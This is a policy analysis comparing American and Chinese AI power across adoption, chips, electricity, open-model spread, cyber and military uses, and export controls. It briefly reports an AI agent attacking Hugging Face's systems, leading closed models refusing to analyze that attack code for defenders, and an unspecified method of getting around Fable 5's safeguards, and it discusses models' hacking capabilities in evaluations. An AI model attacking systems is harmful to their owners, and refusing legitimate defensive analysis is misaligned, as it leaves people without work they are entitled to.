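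China shows signs of catching up. China Innovation Watch, which summarizes Stanford University's AI Index, reports that China and Europe had the largest increases in organizations' use of generative AI in 2025. But China Daily reports that in a survey of 1,350 chief executives in 11 markets, 79% of the Chinese respondents were concerned about the high cost of technology infrastructure, a larger share than the global average.

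On this evidence, neither country has a clear lead in overall use. The United States is probably ahead in the share of people who use AI and in how intensively they use it. China may be ahead among large companies, though the surveys disagree about this too.

### Robots and factories

China's clearest lead is in industrial robots. Its factories had about 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, more than five times the 393,700 in American factories, according to CSIS. China's share of new installations also grew that year, while American installations fell.

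But most of these robots do not use the kind of AI at issue here. A typical welding robot repeats movements programmed by an engineer, so better language models do not improve it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* expects robots to rely more on AI in the near future. It also notes that Japanese and European firms have about 85% of the market for traditional industrial robots, although Chinese makers are more competitive in cheaper, software-intensive types. China's lead in robots is therefore good evidence that its factories can adopt new machines quickly, but weaker evidence that they are adopting AI.

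Humanoid robots depend more on AI, but there are still very few of them. Companies shipped about 19,100 worldwide in the first half of 2026, over 97% of them from Chinese makers, according to OODA Loop's *China Humanoid Makers Hold 97% of Global Shipments, Report Says* (2026). That total is less than 1% of the number of industrial robots in Chinese factories. Chan says carmakers are only experimenting with humanoids on their assembly lines. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that the software, hardware and data robots need to navigate changing surroundings on their own don't yet exist at scale.

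RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China* covers companies that develop AI themselves and leaves out those that only use it. The researchers started with 26,629 organizations and kept 743 American and 438 Chinese companies. They didn't ask firms whether they used AI. Many reports in August 2026 treated the study as evidence that China leads in using AI in the physical world. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, identifies it as the study behind those reports.

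The Chinese developers do concentrate more on physical industries. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, gives these shares:

| Developers working on | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 30% | 15% |
| Transport | 26% | 15% |
| Humanoid robots | 12% | 2% |
| Health care | 17% | 28% |
| Scientific research | 5% | 10% |

The gap mostly disappears when one counts companies instead of comparing percentages. Because the American sample is so much larger, 30% of the Chinese developers is about 131 companies and 15% of the American ones is about 111. In transport, there are 114 Chinese companies and 111 American ones. China has many more only in humanoid robots, about 53 to 15. The Chinese counts are also minimums because, according to a longer summary on Huxiu, Chinese companies disclose less about themselves, so RAND's researchers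 were more likely to miss some of them.

The same data show one possible advantage for China in adoption. About 57% of the Chinese developers belong to diversified groups, such as carmakers or power companies, compared with 29% of the American ones. About 16% of the Chinese developers work mainly for their parent company, compared with 10% of the American ones. A developer inside a carmaker can try its product in the group's factory and learn what the engineers there need, while an independent startup has to find a customer first.

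### Whether electricity limits either country

China has little difficulty powering its AI chips, as Huang pointed out. It generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the United States, according to CSIS. If each H100 equivalent draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's estimate would use about 37 terawatt-hours running all year, or 0.4% of China's 2023 generation. Even if less efficient Chinese chips used three times as much, the share would be only a little over 1%.

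According to Chan, China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. Solar panels and wind turbines usually run well below full capacity, but the new plants will still produce far more electricity than China's AI chips can use.

Electricity has been a limit in the United States. CNAS calls power for data centers the most common constraint on American AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern late in 2025. Chan reports that the International Energy Agency expects American data centers to use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 9% of the country's electricity demand and more than twice what they used in 2024. Even if the country has enough power overall, a company may have to wait for permits, transformers or a grid connection.

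These delays can also worsen the later chip shortage. Companies that expect to be short of power order fewer chips, so chipmakers build fewer factories. If chip supply catches up in 2027, electricity could again hold American companies back. China would have to obtain many times more chips before it had the same problem.

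## Whose models and chips other countries use

Wide use of AI at home can make a country richer, and wide use of its AI abroad might also give it power over other countries. A supplier with many foreign customers earns money to develop its next products. Programmers learn its tools and may be reluctant to learn others, and its technical formats can become standards that competitors have to follow. If customers have no other supplier, the supplier's government can also threaten to cut them off.

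Some people who make this argument think a country is ahead if most of the world's AI runs on its chips. Others count models, or the tokens they generate for users. The Trump administration wants American companies to lead in both chips and models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting complete packages of American chips, software, models and applications.

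### Huang's case for an American tech stack

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of judging the competition by whose chips developers use. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), an event transcript, he divides the AI industry into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Huang wants AI developers everywhere, including in China, to build on the "American tech stack", which for Nvidia means its chips and the software written for them.

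Huang cites Huawei's success in 5G phone networks as a precedent. In his account, foreign restrictions left Huawei with a billion Chinese phone users to itself. Huawei used that market to grow, then sold equipment to countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. Huang expects an "AI Belt and Road" to follow, in which Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia develop their own chips and software and export them. He argues that whoever arrives first will be hard to replace because others will have built on its products.

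The 5G precedent only partly supports this. In 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment, but gave them until the end of 2027. Huawei's sales had made its equipment slow and expensive to replace, but they didn't enable Beijing to block the order.

China also has few AI chips to export. Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) say in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that China can't make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone foreign customers. If Huawei exported a tenth of the computing power that IFP expects it to produce in 2026, its exports would equal 0.1% to 0.2% of American production. Huang said that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the Western industry grew by 20% to 30%. But the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so Chinese AI chipmakers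 that only doubled their output would fall further behind. For now, American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centers, and Huang's warning is about what might happen later.

### How far Chinese open models have spread

China does much better when analysts count open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. The report also counted derivatives, which are models made by adapting existing ones, and the tokens open models generated for users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

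| Chinese share of | Earlier | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads to date | 29% (March 2025) | 56% |
| New derivatives each month | 10% (November 2023) | 70% |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter | 3% (late 2024) | 73% |

China's lead in downloads depends on one company. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models. All other Chinese developers together have about 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama models.

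Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A program that fetches a model every time it runs a test may add thousands of downloads, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it for years adds one. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion downloads in six months, or about 500 million a month. That is over three times what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. Part of the difference may come from growth and part from counting more kinds of models.

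According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report by Hugging Face, people and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search text, 1.55 billion times in seven months. Those downloads probably gave no one geopolitical influence.

Derivatives are better evidence because adapting a model takes some work. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. According to The AI Wire, most American open models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters build on Chinese ones.

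The evidence on large models is mixed. After adjusting for size and time since release, Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times as many downloads as expected, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected. Yet the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi together served 58% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026.

None of these counts includes closed models such as Claude and Gemini, which are available only through a company's service, so China's lead is limited to the open part of the market. Researchers also seem to accept Chinese models more readily than corporate legal departments do. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American and Chinese scientists refer to Chinese open models at similar rates, but that US patents hardly ever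 mention them. They suspect that American companies use these models more than they disclose.

### Chinese models on American chips

A country can gain share in models while its rival gains share in chips. Bresnick describes American-owned data centers, filled with American chips, that rent capacity to companies serving Chinese models worldwide. At least 16 companies headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia also helps customers run Chinese models on its chips.

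If a Brazilian bank used a DeepSeek model through Amazon's cloud, that would count as a success for the United States in chips and for China in models. Huang would be fairly content with this, since he told Patel that the bad outcome would be for the world's AI models to run best on non-American hardware. Bresnick sees a contradiction in American policy, because the administration would also want the bank to choose an American model.

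Most of the bank's money stays with American companies. DeepSeek gains a reputation and perhaps some loyal programmers, but it may earn nothing from a model that anyone can download. Some Chinese developers try to collect a share of the money. According to Bresnick, Moonshot's license for its Kimi K3 model sets terms for companies with more than $20 million in sales. Rai reports that Alibaba earns money more directly, by selling Qwen through its own cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa.

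Low-priced models also earn a smaller share of revenue than their share of tokens suggests. If Chinese models generated 70% of all tokens at $1 per million, and American models generated the other 30% at $10 per million, the Chinese models would bring in only 19% of the revenue. Their developers would earn even less than that if other companies hosted the models.

Luong argues that wide adoption still helps Chinese developers because it leads to improvements, which attract more users. Jin and colleagues provide some evidence that adoption leads to improvements. They found that the best derivatives of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard benchmarks. But American developers can also learn from published derivatives. And when an American company hosts a Chinese model, that company receives the users' requests, so the Chinese developer may learn little from them. Alibaba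 can learn much more from customers of its own cloud.

### How hard it is to switch

Huang's argument depends on customers finding it hard to change chips. Patel replied that the leading developers already switch between them. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Patel added that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China, but Chinese competitors had taken over anyway. Huang answered that buyers can easily change cars, but computing is more like the x86 and ARM processor designs, which have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. He also said that moving a model to another kind of chip takes a lot of work.

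Both can be right, because the cost of switching depends mostly on the software, not the number of chips. Suppose adapting the software costs $20 million. A developer that spends $4 billion a year on compute recovers that within a year even if the new chips are only 0.5% cheaper to use. A ministry that spends $10 million a year would need 20 years to recover it, even if the new chips were 10% cheaper. Huang's point therefore applies better to the smaller customers he mentioned in the Middle East and the global south than to frontier developers.

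Many small customers never have to adapt models to new chips themselves, because a cloud company can adapt a popular model once and spread the cost over thousands of customers. Lock-in should be strongest for organizations that own their chips and have written a lot of software for them.

Patel also doubted that Huawei could win many customers abroad with chips made on a much older manufacturing process. In Patel's view, models would have to be so well suited to Huawei's chips that they ran better on them than on far more advanced Nvidia chips. Huang replied that manufacturing matters less than people think. He estimated that better transistors made Nvidia's Blackwell chips only about 75% better than the previous generation, while all the improvements together made them 50 times better. If he is right, a country with older factories has a better chance of competing than Patel supposed. But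 the other improvements came from chip design and software, where Nvidia is also strong.

Users seem to switch models much more easily than chips. In January 2025 Meta's models generated 37% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter. A year later none of them was among the ten most used, according to Lambert and Brand. Models from European developers, mainly the French company Mistral, were the basis for 58% of new derivative models in January 2024 and 4% two years later. Leadership in open models passed from Europe to the United States and then to China in about two years. If early popularity strongly locked users in, Mistral or Meta would still be ahead.

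Some models remain in use long after their release. Llama's share of new derivatives has stayed at around a tenth even though Meta has released few open models lately, and The AI Wire notes that 13 of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022. Companies seem to leave small models in place for years once they have built them into other software, but they replace the models that write text and code, the ones governments care about most, as soon as something better or cheaper comes along.

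### What a supplier can cut off

A supplier's power over its customers depends on how they get their AI. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the provider of a hosted model can monitor its use and withdraw it, but nobody can recall parameters that others have copied.

| How a foreign firm gets AI | What Washington could stop | What Beijing could stop |
|---|---|---|
| American model, from its developer | Access, at once | Nothing |
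| Chinese model, from Alibaba's cloud | Sales of new American chips to the data center | Access, at once |
| Chinese open-weight model, from an American cloud | Access through that cloud | Future versions |
| Chinese open-weight model, on the firm's own Nvidia chips | Sales of new chips | Future versions |

In the third row, Washington has more control over access to a Chinese model than Beijing does. In the fourth, neither government can stop the firm from using what it already has. Hugging Face benefited from this kind of independence after an AI agent attacked its systems. The AI Wire reports that leading closed models refused to analyze the attack code, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own infrastructure.

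The clearest example of a cutoff came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Anthropic believed the government was worried about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company couldn't easily sort users of a shared service by nationality, so on June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5, it turned both models off for everyone. Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

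How much a cutoff hurts depends on what else the customer can use. In Commey's theoretical model, withholding AI delays only those who can't get a similar capability elsewhere. A foreign firm that lost every American model could still download the best Chinese one. If that model were six to nine months behind, the firm would be set back by roughly that long, plus the time it took to switch. A longer American lead would make the threat of a cutoff more serious, so this form of influence depends partly on frontier training.

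A cutoff of chips works more slowly, because the customer's existing chips keep running. But the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a country that could buy no more chips would after two years have only 15% as much compute as one that started with the same amount and kept pace with the world. It would also have trouble finding another supplier while China has so few chips to spare. A large share of the chip market therefore seems to give a government more lasting leverage than a large share of model use.

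### Whether either government has gained influence

The best evidence for influence through chips comes from the United Arab Emirates. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the government, said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Washington had pressed it to cut its ties to China, and it wanted to keep its access to American technology. This was a real concession, but it came from one company in a country with many other reasons to stay close to the United States.

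The June cutoff is weaker evidence, because Washington wasn't demanding anything from other governments in return for access, but it did show how they might respond. At the G7 summit a few days later, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington, and leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models, according to The National (2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, and promised more money for French AI, according to WOKV. In India, the cutoff prompted proposals for a $5 billion annual fund and wider use of open-source models, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026).

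These were mostly statements and proposals made within a week of the cutoff, but they suggest that a government weakens its hold on customers by using it. Something similar may have happened in China. Jin and colleagues measured how often programmers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. The weekly rate rose much more for Chinese projects than for American ones around major US policy changes, including new chip controls. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused this, but it fits the idea that companies turn to open models when they fear losing access to foreign technology.

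There is less evidence that China has gained influence. Bresnick expects wide use of Chinese models to add to China's soft power, especially in the global south, where Beijing hopes to become the leading provider. But there is no clear public example of a government changing its policy because its firms use Qwen or DeepSeek. American developers are among the heaviest users of Chinese open models, yet the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad in November 2026. The US government is probably the least likely to make concessions to Beijing, so a smaller country that relied on Alibaba's cloud would be a better test.

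## What each factor contributes to cyber and military power

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for a wide range of jobs. Finding an unknown flaw in a rival's software may take the best model available, while steering a drone toward a truck may take only a small model on a cheap chip. The best evidence for the view that frontier training matters most comes from cyber operations.

### Claude Mythos and its followers

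On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had taken a few weeks to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

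Anthropic limited access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use. It wanted them to repair their software before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic described a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed and withheld details of many others until fixes were ready. It later expanded the program. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

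Anthropic's lead over its closest American competitor lasted only weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level cyber tasks in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when its user gave it more guidance.

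AISI sees AI models' hacking skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a country that trains the best general model also gets a strong hacking model, even if it didn't set out to build one, which supports the view that frontier training matters most.

Chinese developers have taken longer to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar to an American model from February in cyber skills and to one from December in overall ability.

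These comparisons were with models older than Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts about seven months ahead of the previous trend. A developer that stayed four to seven months behind that trend would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview.

Some Chinese developers seem to be moving faster than that. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's new model on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole task in one of ten runs, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

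Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The delay was based on Z.ai's own assessment, so it is weaker evidence than the July test. Moonshot evidently could not match Mythos Preview in three months, but a Chinese lab will probably do so within a year of the April announcement.

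Some reports have China catching up even earlier. SecureWorld's *Alert* says GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs. But an attacker also has to turn a bug into a working attack, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's big advance was in that second step.

### A million hackers or a thousand

The frontier view concerns who gets such a model first. Patel's point that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand concerns how many copies a country can run, and so favors the total-compute view. A simple formula shows how the two combine:

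successful attacks = targets tried × share still vulnerable × chance of success against each

A country can break into more networks by using a better model, which raises the chance that each attack succeeds, or more compute, which lets it attack more targets. If Kimi K3 succeeds against one in ten weakly defended networks, and the best American models against six or seven in ten, a country with Kimi K3 can break into the same number by attacking six or seven times as many. It attacks each network only once, so a failed attempt doesn't spoil a later one there.

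Running Kimi K3 in greater numbers would not have helped in another part of the July test, where it achieved the most serious kind of compromise in none of the 41 cases. The best American models achieved it in an average of 20. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success rates against real organizations are probably lower.

China may already have enough chips to run Patel's million hackers. AISI and CAISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens. A million runs of that length, using the 100-billion-parameter model assumed earlier for counting AI workers, would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's stock is 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A tenth of those, working at 10% of peak speed, could complete the runs in a little over eight days. If the true stock were only a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate, the same share of it would take less than three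 months.

The United States could run the same campaign much faster. But once a country has tried every target worth attacking, further attempts add little, and its intelligence officers still have to decide what to do with the access they gain. On this narrow point, Huang's claim that China has enough compute seems more convincing than Patel's reply, as long as China has a good enough model.

More compute remains valuable for other cyber work. Finding another flaw in heavily examined software may require a much longer search. Defenders also have to recheck their own software each time a better model appears, and a country with a large digital economy has a lot of software to check.

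### How long targets stay vulnerable

If only one government knows about a software flaw, nobody can install a fix, so even a careful target is exposed. After the software's maker publishes a fix, the danger depends on how quickly users install it. The speed of this diffusion determines how much protection a staged release can give.

Suppose an American model finds a flaw, the software's maker publishes a fix at once, and a rival gets an equally good model some months later. The table shows the share of systems still vulnerable when the rival gets its model, assuming half of the remaining vulnerable systems install the fix in each period.

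| Time for half the remaining systems to install the fix | Rival 1 month behind | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 6% | under 1% |
| 6 months | 89% | 63% | 45% |
| 2 years | 97% | 89% | 82% |

A four-month lead helps a country a lot only if it patches quickly. If patching takes two years, extending the lead to seven months lowers the share of systems still vulnerable only from 89% to 82%. Cutting patching time to six months would lower it to 63%, even with a four-month lead.

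Many systems are in the slow group. An industry executive quoted by SecureWorld expects cheap open-weight models to do the most damage to security cameras, building controls and industrial equipment, because owners of these devices often don't know what they have and seldom update it. Anthropic thinks defending the world's software may take years, while models improve substantially within months.

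Staged release also works less well with open-weight models. Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access to its hosted models, whereas Z.ai can only delay publication. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies no longer think anyone can keep these capabilities from malicious users. The agencies issued a joint call to action in June.

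Investigators have caught Chinese hackers in American power grids, water utilities, ports and pipelines in recent years, ChinaTalk notes. The hackers didn't need a model like Mythos to get in. ChinaTalk also expects any first-mover advantage in software to be short-lived, because opponents can disconnect important systems from the internet or divide up their networks. It adds that no hacking model could keep the Strait of Hormuz open to shipping, because that would take ships, aircraft and ammunition.

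### What a military innovation demands

Conventional forces can rarely use a new technology as quickly as a hacking team can. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) explains such differences with "adoption-capacity theory", which holds that how far an innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it.

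Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganization. A navy has to pay for the ships and aircraft, then learn to fight with them as a single force. Most countries never tried, and instead bought submarines and missiles that could threaten other countries' carriers. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganization. They became easier to acquire as knowledge spread, and a government could build up a program gradually.

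Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group has to recruit and organize differently to use it. Horowitz thinks this helps explain why al-Qaeda adopted it while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Those older groups had succeeded with other methods and found it harder to change.

The leader's existing strength can become a disadvantage. When Britain introduced the dreadnought, a much more powerful battleship, it made older battleships obsolete, including its own. Germany was behind but gained on Britain because it had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon.

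The factor that matters most depends on the military use. Frontier training matters most for hacking, because a frontier model costs billions to train but a small agency can use it without reorganizing an army. Breadth of deployment matters most for supply planning. The software may be cheap to buy, but it works only if thousands of units keep accurate records and their officers act on its advice.

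Costs are also falling for countries that can accept a weaker model. AISI estimated that a long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How electricity changed warfare

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply Ding's argument about general-purpose technologies to armed forces. They expect such a technology to change warfare through many separate improvements, to help factories produce more weapons, and to have its largest effects only after decades. They also expect armed forces backed by a strong civilian industry to gain the most.

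Electricity is their main historical case. Around 1900, people imagined electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Armies and navies got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of ships' guns instead. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever," but ten years later warships could hardly operate without it.

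The changes came slowly, even in leading countries. The first practical industrial generators date from the 1870s, but British warships did not widely use radio and electrical gun control until about 1914. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers feared losing authority over their own ships.

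Electricity also changed what factories could produce. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the war's end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Electrification was only one reason for the increase, but it made mass production much easier.

An early success with a technology can be a misleading sign of a country's later military strength. Russian forces pioneered radio jamming in war in 1904. But in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones, and German forces could read detailed Russian orders sent by radio. Germany won the battle and took 100,000 prisoners. The Russian military had paid for research and trained scientists, but the country had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign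 suppliers.

Russia was poorer than Britain overall, so Ding and Dafoe also compare the two countries' submarines. The technology behind submarines has few other uses. Russia lagged Britain much less in submarines than in military communications, which suggests that its weak electrical industry mattered.

The comparison doesn't fully rule out poverty as the cause. Russia needed a few hundred specialists to run 18 submarines, but fixing its communications required equipment and trained operators for an army of millions. A poor country could manage the submarines and fail at the communications even if its electrical companies were good. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case is limited evidence.

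They also disagree with writers who think commercial AI will narrow the military gap between countries because it spreads easily. They reply that anyone can buy a generator, but electrifying an army is much harder. Horowitz, who raised the possibility of a narrowing gap, also noted that the cost of compute could keep the most advanced AI out of reach for all but the richest countries.

This theory does not clearly favor the United States or China today. The United States has long had a broad base of AI engineers and companies, which should help its forces adapt models to many jobs. China has far more factory robots, and its manufacturers could probably expand production of simple weapons faster in a long war. Ding and Dafoe would count both countries' strengths as military advantages.

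### What armed forces use AI for now

The United States has bought access to frontier models for its armed forces. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together the four contracts are worth at most $800 million, about a tenth of 1% of one year's US defense budget. That December the department opened GenAI.mil, a service that initially gave department staff access to Google's Gemini. These purchases don't show that units fight any better with frontier models.

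The department has spent more on at least one program, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and identifies possible targets. In May 2025 it raised the program's spending limit to nearly $1.3 billion. In April 2026 ChinaTalk credited AI in targeting and logistics with helping the United States carry out an air campaign of unprecedented scale over Iran. This is the best recent sign that AI already matters in conventional war, but it is a commentator's judgment and does not separate the effect of AI from that of American aircraft, intelligence and training.

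The political scientist Andreas Kruck calls the United States the leading military AI power but says it has trouble controlling innovation led by private companies. A government can struggle to decide how to use the best model in the world even when a company in its own country has it.

China's military calls its own AI program "intelligentization". At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and robotic "wolves". The parade showed that the military has this equipment, but not that ordinary units have trained with it. China's military also wants American chips. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has said that China doesn't need them to build its military, but according to ChinaTalk, CSET researchers can find Chinese military purchase orders for Nvidia hardware in public records.

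Such orders are a sign of demand, but many weapons need very little compute. A drone might use a small model to follow a vehicle after jamming has cut the drone's radio link. If the model needs 10 billion operations per image and examines 30 images a second, it performs 300 billion operations per second. A million such drones would do about as much arithmetic as 300 H100s at peak speed. The drones would still need cameras, motors, explosives and factories to assemble them.

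The table gives a rough judgment of what matters most for different uses.

| Use | Need for a frontier model | Compute to run it | Integration and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown software flaws | High | High for long searches | Low |
| Protecting national networks | Moderate | High | High |
| Guiding a drone to its target | Low | Very low, on board | Moderate |
| Sorting images and intercepted messages | Moderate | High | High |
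| Planning supplies and repairs | Low to moderate | Low | High |

Total compute matters most where a military has to process huge amounts of information continuously, such as images. A country with few chips can still examine the most important images, but it must ignore more of the rest. For most other conventional uses, it is harder to connect the software to equipment, test it and train people to rely on it only when they should than to get enough compute.

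### How far more capable AI could change the pattern

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. The use of AI over Iran doesn't contradict this, because armies also used searchlights and telegraphs long before electricity had its largest effects. A more serious objection is that a much more capable AI might design weapons and write software, as people who hold the frontier view expect, which electricity could not do.

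How much time AI would save depends on the equipment. Suppose a new missile takes eight years, with three spent on design and software and five on testing, contracts, production and training. If AI makes the design and software work ten times as fast, the missile still takes more than five years. But if a better model can improve thousands of drones already in service, a military might install it within weeks. The first surprises are therefore more likely to come from new software on existing weapons than from entirely new weapons.

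Military competition could favor the side with more equipment as well as the side with the better model. If the United States had a model that made each drone twice as effective, China could offset it with twice as many older drones, unless the model let American forces do something that no number of older drones could match. ChinaTalk expects militaries to need large stocks of weapons until AI can run robots that build other robots.

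Military exercises could give early evidence on whether the history of electricity is still a good guide to AI. If ordinary units regularly use new models within a year of release, and beat similar units without them, frontier training matters more for conventional war than that history suggests. If new models stay in headquarters and special projects for a decade, the delay will resemble the one that slowed the adoption of radio.

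## What each view implies for export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted chips suited to large training runs, the number of chips most countries could buy, chips suited to running finished models, and remote access to chips abroad. It has since loosened or dropped some of these restrictions. Each measure makes the most sense under one of the three views, though officials often had more than one aim.

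### Limits on individual chips

The first export controls fit the frontier view. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), a commentary in favor of looser controls, cites Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, who says the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Many experts thought at the time that better models came mainly from more data, parameters and compute.

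The 2022 rule required a license only for chips that exceeded two limits. Their links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, and their arithmetic had to score at least 4,800 on a measure that later rules call total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

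Fast links between chips matter most in training, so the rule's link-speed threshold targeted large training runs. But Nvidia could easily comply by selling China the H800, a chip with slower links, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the link test and required a license for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, however slow their links. It also limited performance per unit of chip area so that companies couldn't get around the rule by selling more of a smaller chip.

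But the 2023 limits did not cover memory. Nvidia's H20 had a TPP of only about 2,400, yet its large, fast memory made it good for inference. Someone worried only about frontier training could accept this gap, but someone who thought total compute or wide deployment mattered could not.

### Country quotas

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, limited total compute. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the framework's three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban, and a middle tier of all other countries faced caps. Most countries in the middle tier could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027 before buyers needed special authorization. The largest American cloud companies also had to keep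 at least half of their compute in the United States.

By the rough count used earlier, 50,000 H100s could run half a million AI workers, but they would need 13 months for the example training run that 200,000 H100s finish in 98 days. The quotas would have let most countries use AI while keeping frontier training in the United States and a few partner countries. Rhodium also saw a motive closer to the diffusion view, which was to make other countries depend on American data centers and standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

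Companies and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework. The bureau formally removed most of the framework in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

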